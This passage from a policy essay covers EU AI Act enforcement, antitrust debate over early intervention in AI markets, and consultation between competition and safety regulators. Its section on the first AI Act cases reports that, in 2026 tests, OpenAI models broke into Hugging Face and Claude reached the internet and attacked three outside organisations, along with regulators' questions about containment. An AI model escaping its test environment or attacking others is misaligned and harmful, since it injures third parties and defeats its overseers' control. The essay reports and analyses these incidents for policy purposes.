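To deter violations, however, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain. A developer with $20 billion in revenue faces a fine of up to $600 million under the AI Act. If the Commission caught half of all violators and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be $300 million. That would deter a violation worth $250 million to the developer, but not one worth $400 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the developer far more than the fine.

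### The first AI Act cases

During tests in summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet and attacked three outside organisations. A competition authority would have had no remedy to order, even if it had found that both companies dominated their markets, because the attacks involved no merger, agreement between competitors or attempt to exclude a rival.

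The European Commission can also act under the AI Act, because the Act's duties don't depend on market power. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August. Within weeks it used them for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

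In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

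The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

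The cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market, which makes some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It might also argue that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that a test stops being internal once the model enters another company's computers. If these arguments fail, the Act will apply to models on sale but give the EU little control over the more capable ones that have not been released.

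### Is it too early to intervene, or nearly too late?

Narechania and Sitaraman base their case for early action on a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, officials know too little to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, its owners are powerful enough to resist. Narechania and Sitaraman would act now because the supply structure, with its few chip designers and cloud providers, changes much more slowly than the models.

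Barnett's *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) compares pre-emptive antitrust action to arresting people for crimes they have not yet committed. Nokia and BlackBerry once looked unbeatable in mobile phones, but both collapsed after the iPhone appeared. Barnett also argues that partnerships between platforms and developers are usually non-exclusive and help newcomers enter, because platforms supply capital and computing while developers supply ideas. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) adds that pre-emptive remedies for a shortage of data would probably harm innovation, and that existing US antitrust law is flexible enough to deal with abuses if they occur.

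The history of digital markets supports both sides. Nokia lost its lead in mobile phones, but Google has led web search for more than two decades. Contrary to the pattern Barnett describes, OpenAI had to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft for years, yet Microsoft gave up this exclusivity without a court order. New rivals may also emerge before a court chooses a remedy, as the judge in the Google search case found with generative AI.

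Officials can settle part of the dispute by comparing each remedy's cost with its expected benefit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the market will tip, at a cost to society of $100 billion. An early remedy that would prevent this is worth up to $20 billion. A portability rule that costs $1 billion would be well worth adopting. Separating cloud providers from model developers would not be if it cost $30 billion in lost innovation, unless the chance of tipping rose above 30%.

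Real estimates would be much rougher, so it also matters whether officials can undo a mistake. They can repeal a portability rule or let an exclusivity ban expire, but they can't easily put a divided company back together. It therefore makes sense to adopt portability rules and bans on harmful exclusivity early, and to delay separation and price control until measures such as turnover among the leading companies clearly worsen.

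### How competition and safety bodies could consult each other

European law has a model for consultation between regulators. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's highest court ruled that the authority could consider whether Meta had broken data protection law but had to consult the data protection regulators. The authority could not contradict a decision those regulators had already made. If they did not answer within a reasonable time, the authority could continue its own investigation.

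A similar duty for AI could work in both directions. Before ordering a developer to open its model to rivals, a competition authority would send the draft order to a safety body, such as the EU's AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute. The safety body would report whether the model can do anything dangerous that open-weight models cannot, which customers need vetting and what records the developer should keep. If an open-weight model already has the same abilities, safety is a weak reason for the developer to refuse access.

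Before withdrawing a model, a safety regulator would likewise ask the competition authority what would happen to the model's customers. If a regulator withdrew all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and their customers divided their spending among the remaining suppliers in proportion to those suppliers' current shares, Google's share of business spending on model APIs would rise from 21% to about 64%, on Menlo Ventures' figures for late 2025. The regulator might still have to act, but it could restrict only the dangerous functions or give customers time to move.

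Thirty days should be enough for most consultations, but in an emergency the safety regulator should act first and consult afterwards. The EU could start soonest because the AI Office and the competition department are both part of the Commission. In the US, the FTC could ask CAISI for advice, but CAISI mainly tests models and sets no binding rules. In any jurisdiction, the authorities should publish their opinions after removing trade secrets and attack methods. This would make it harder for a company to tell one authority that its model is too dangerous to share while telling another that it is safe to sell.
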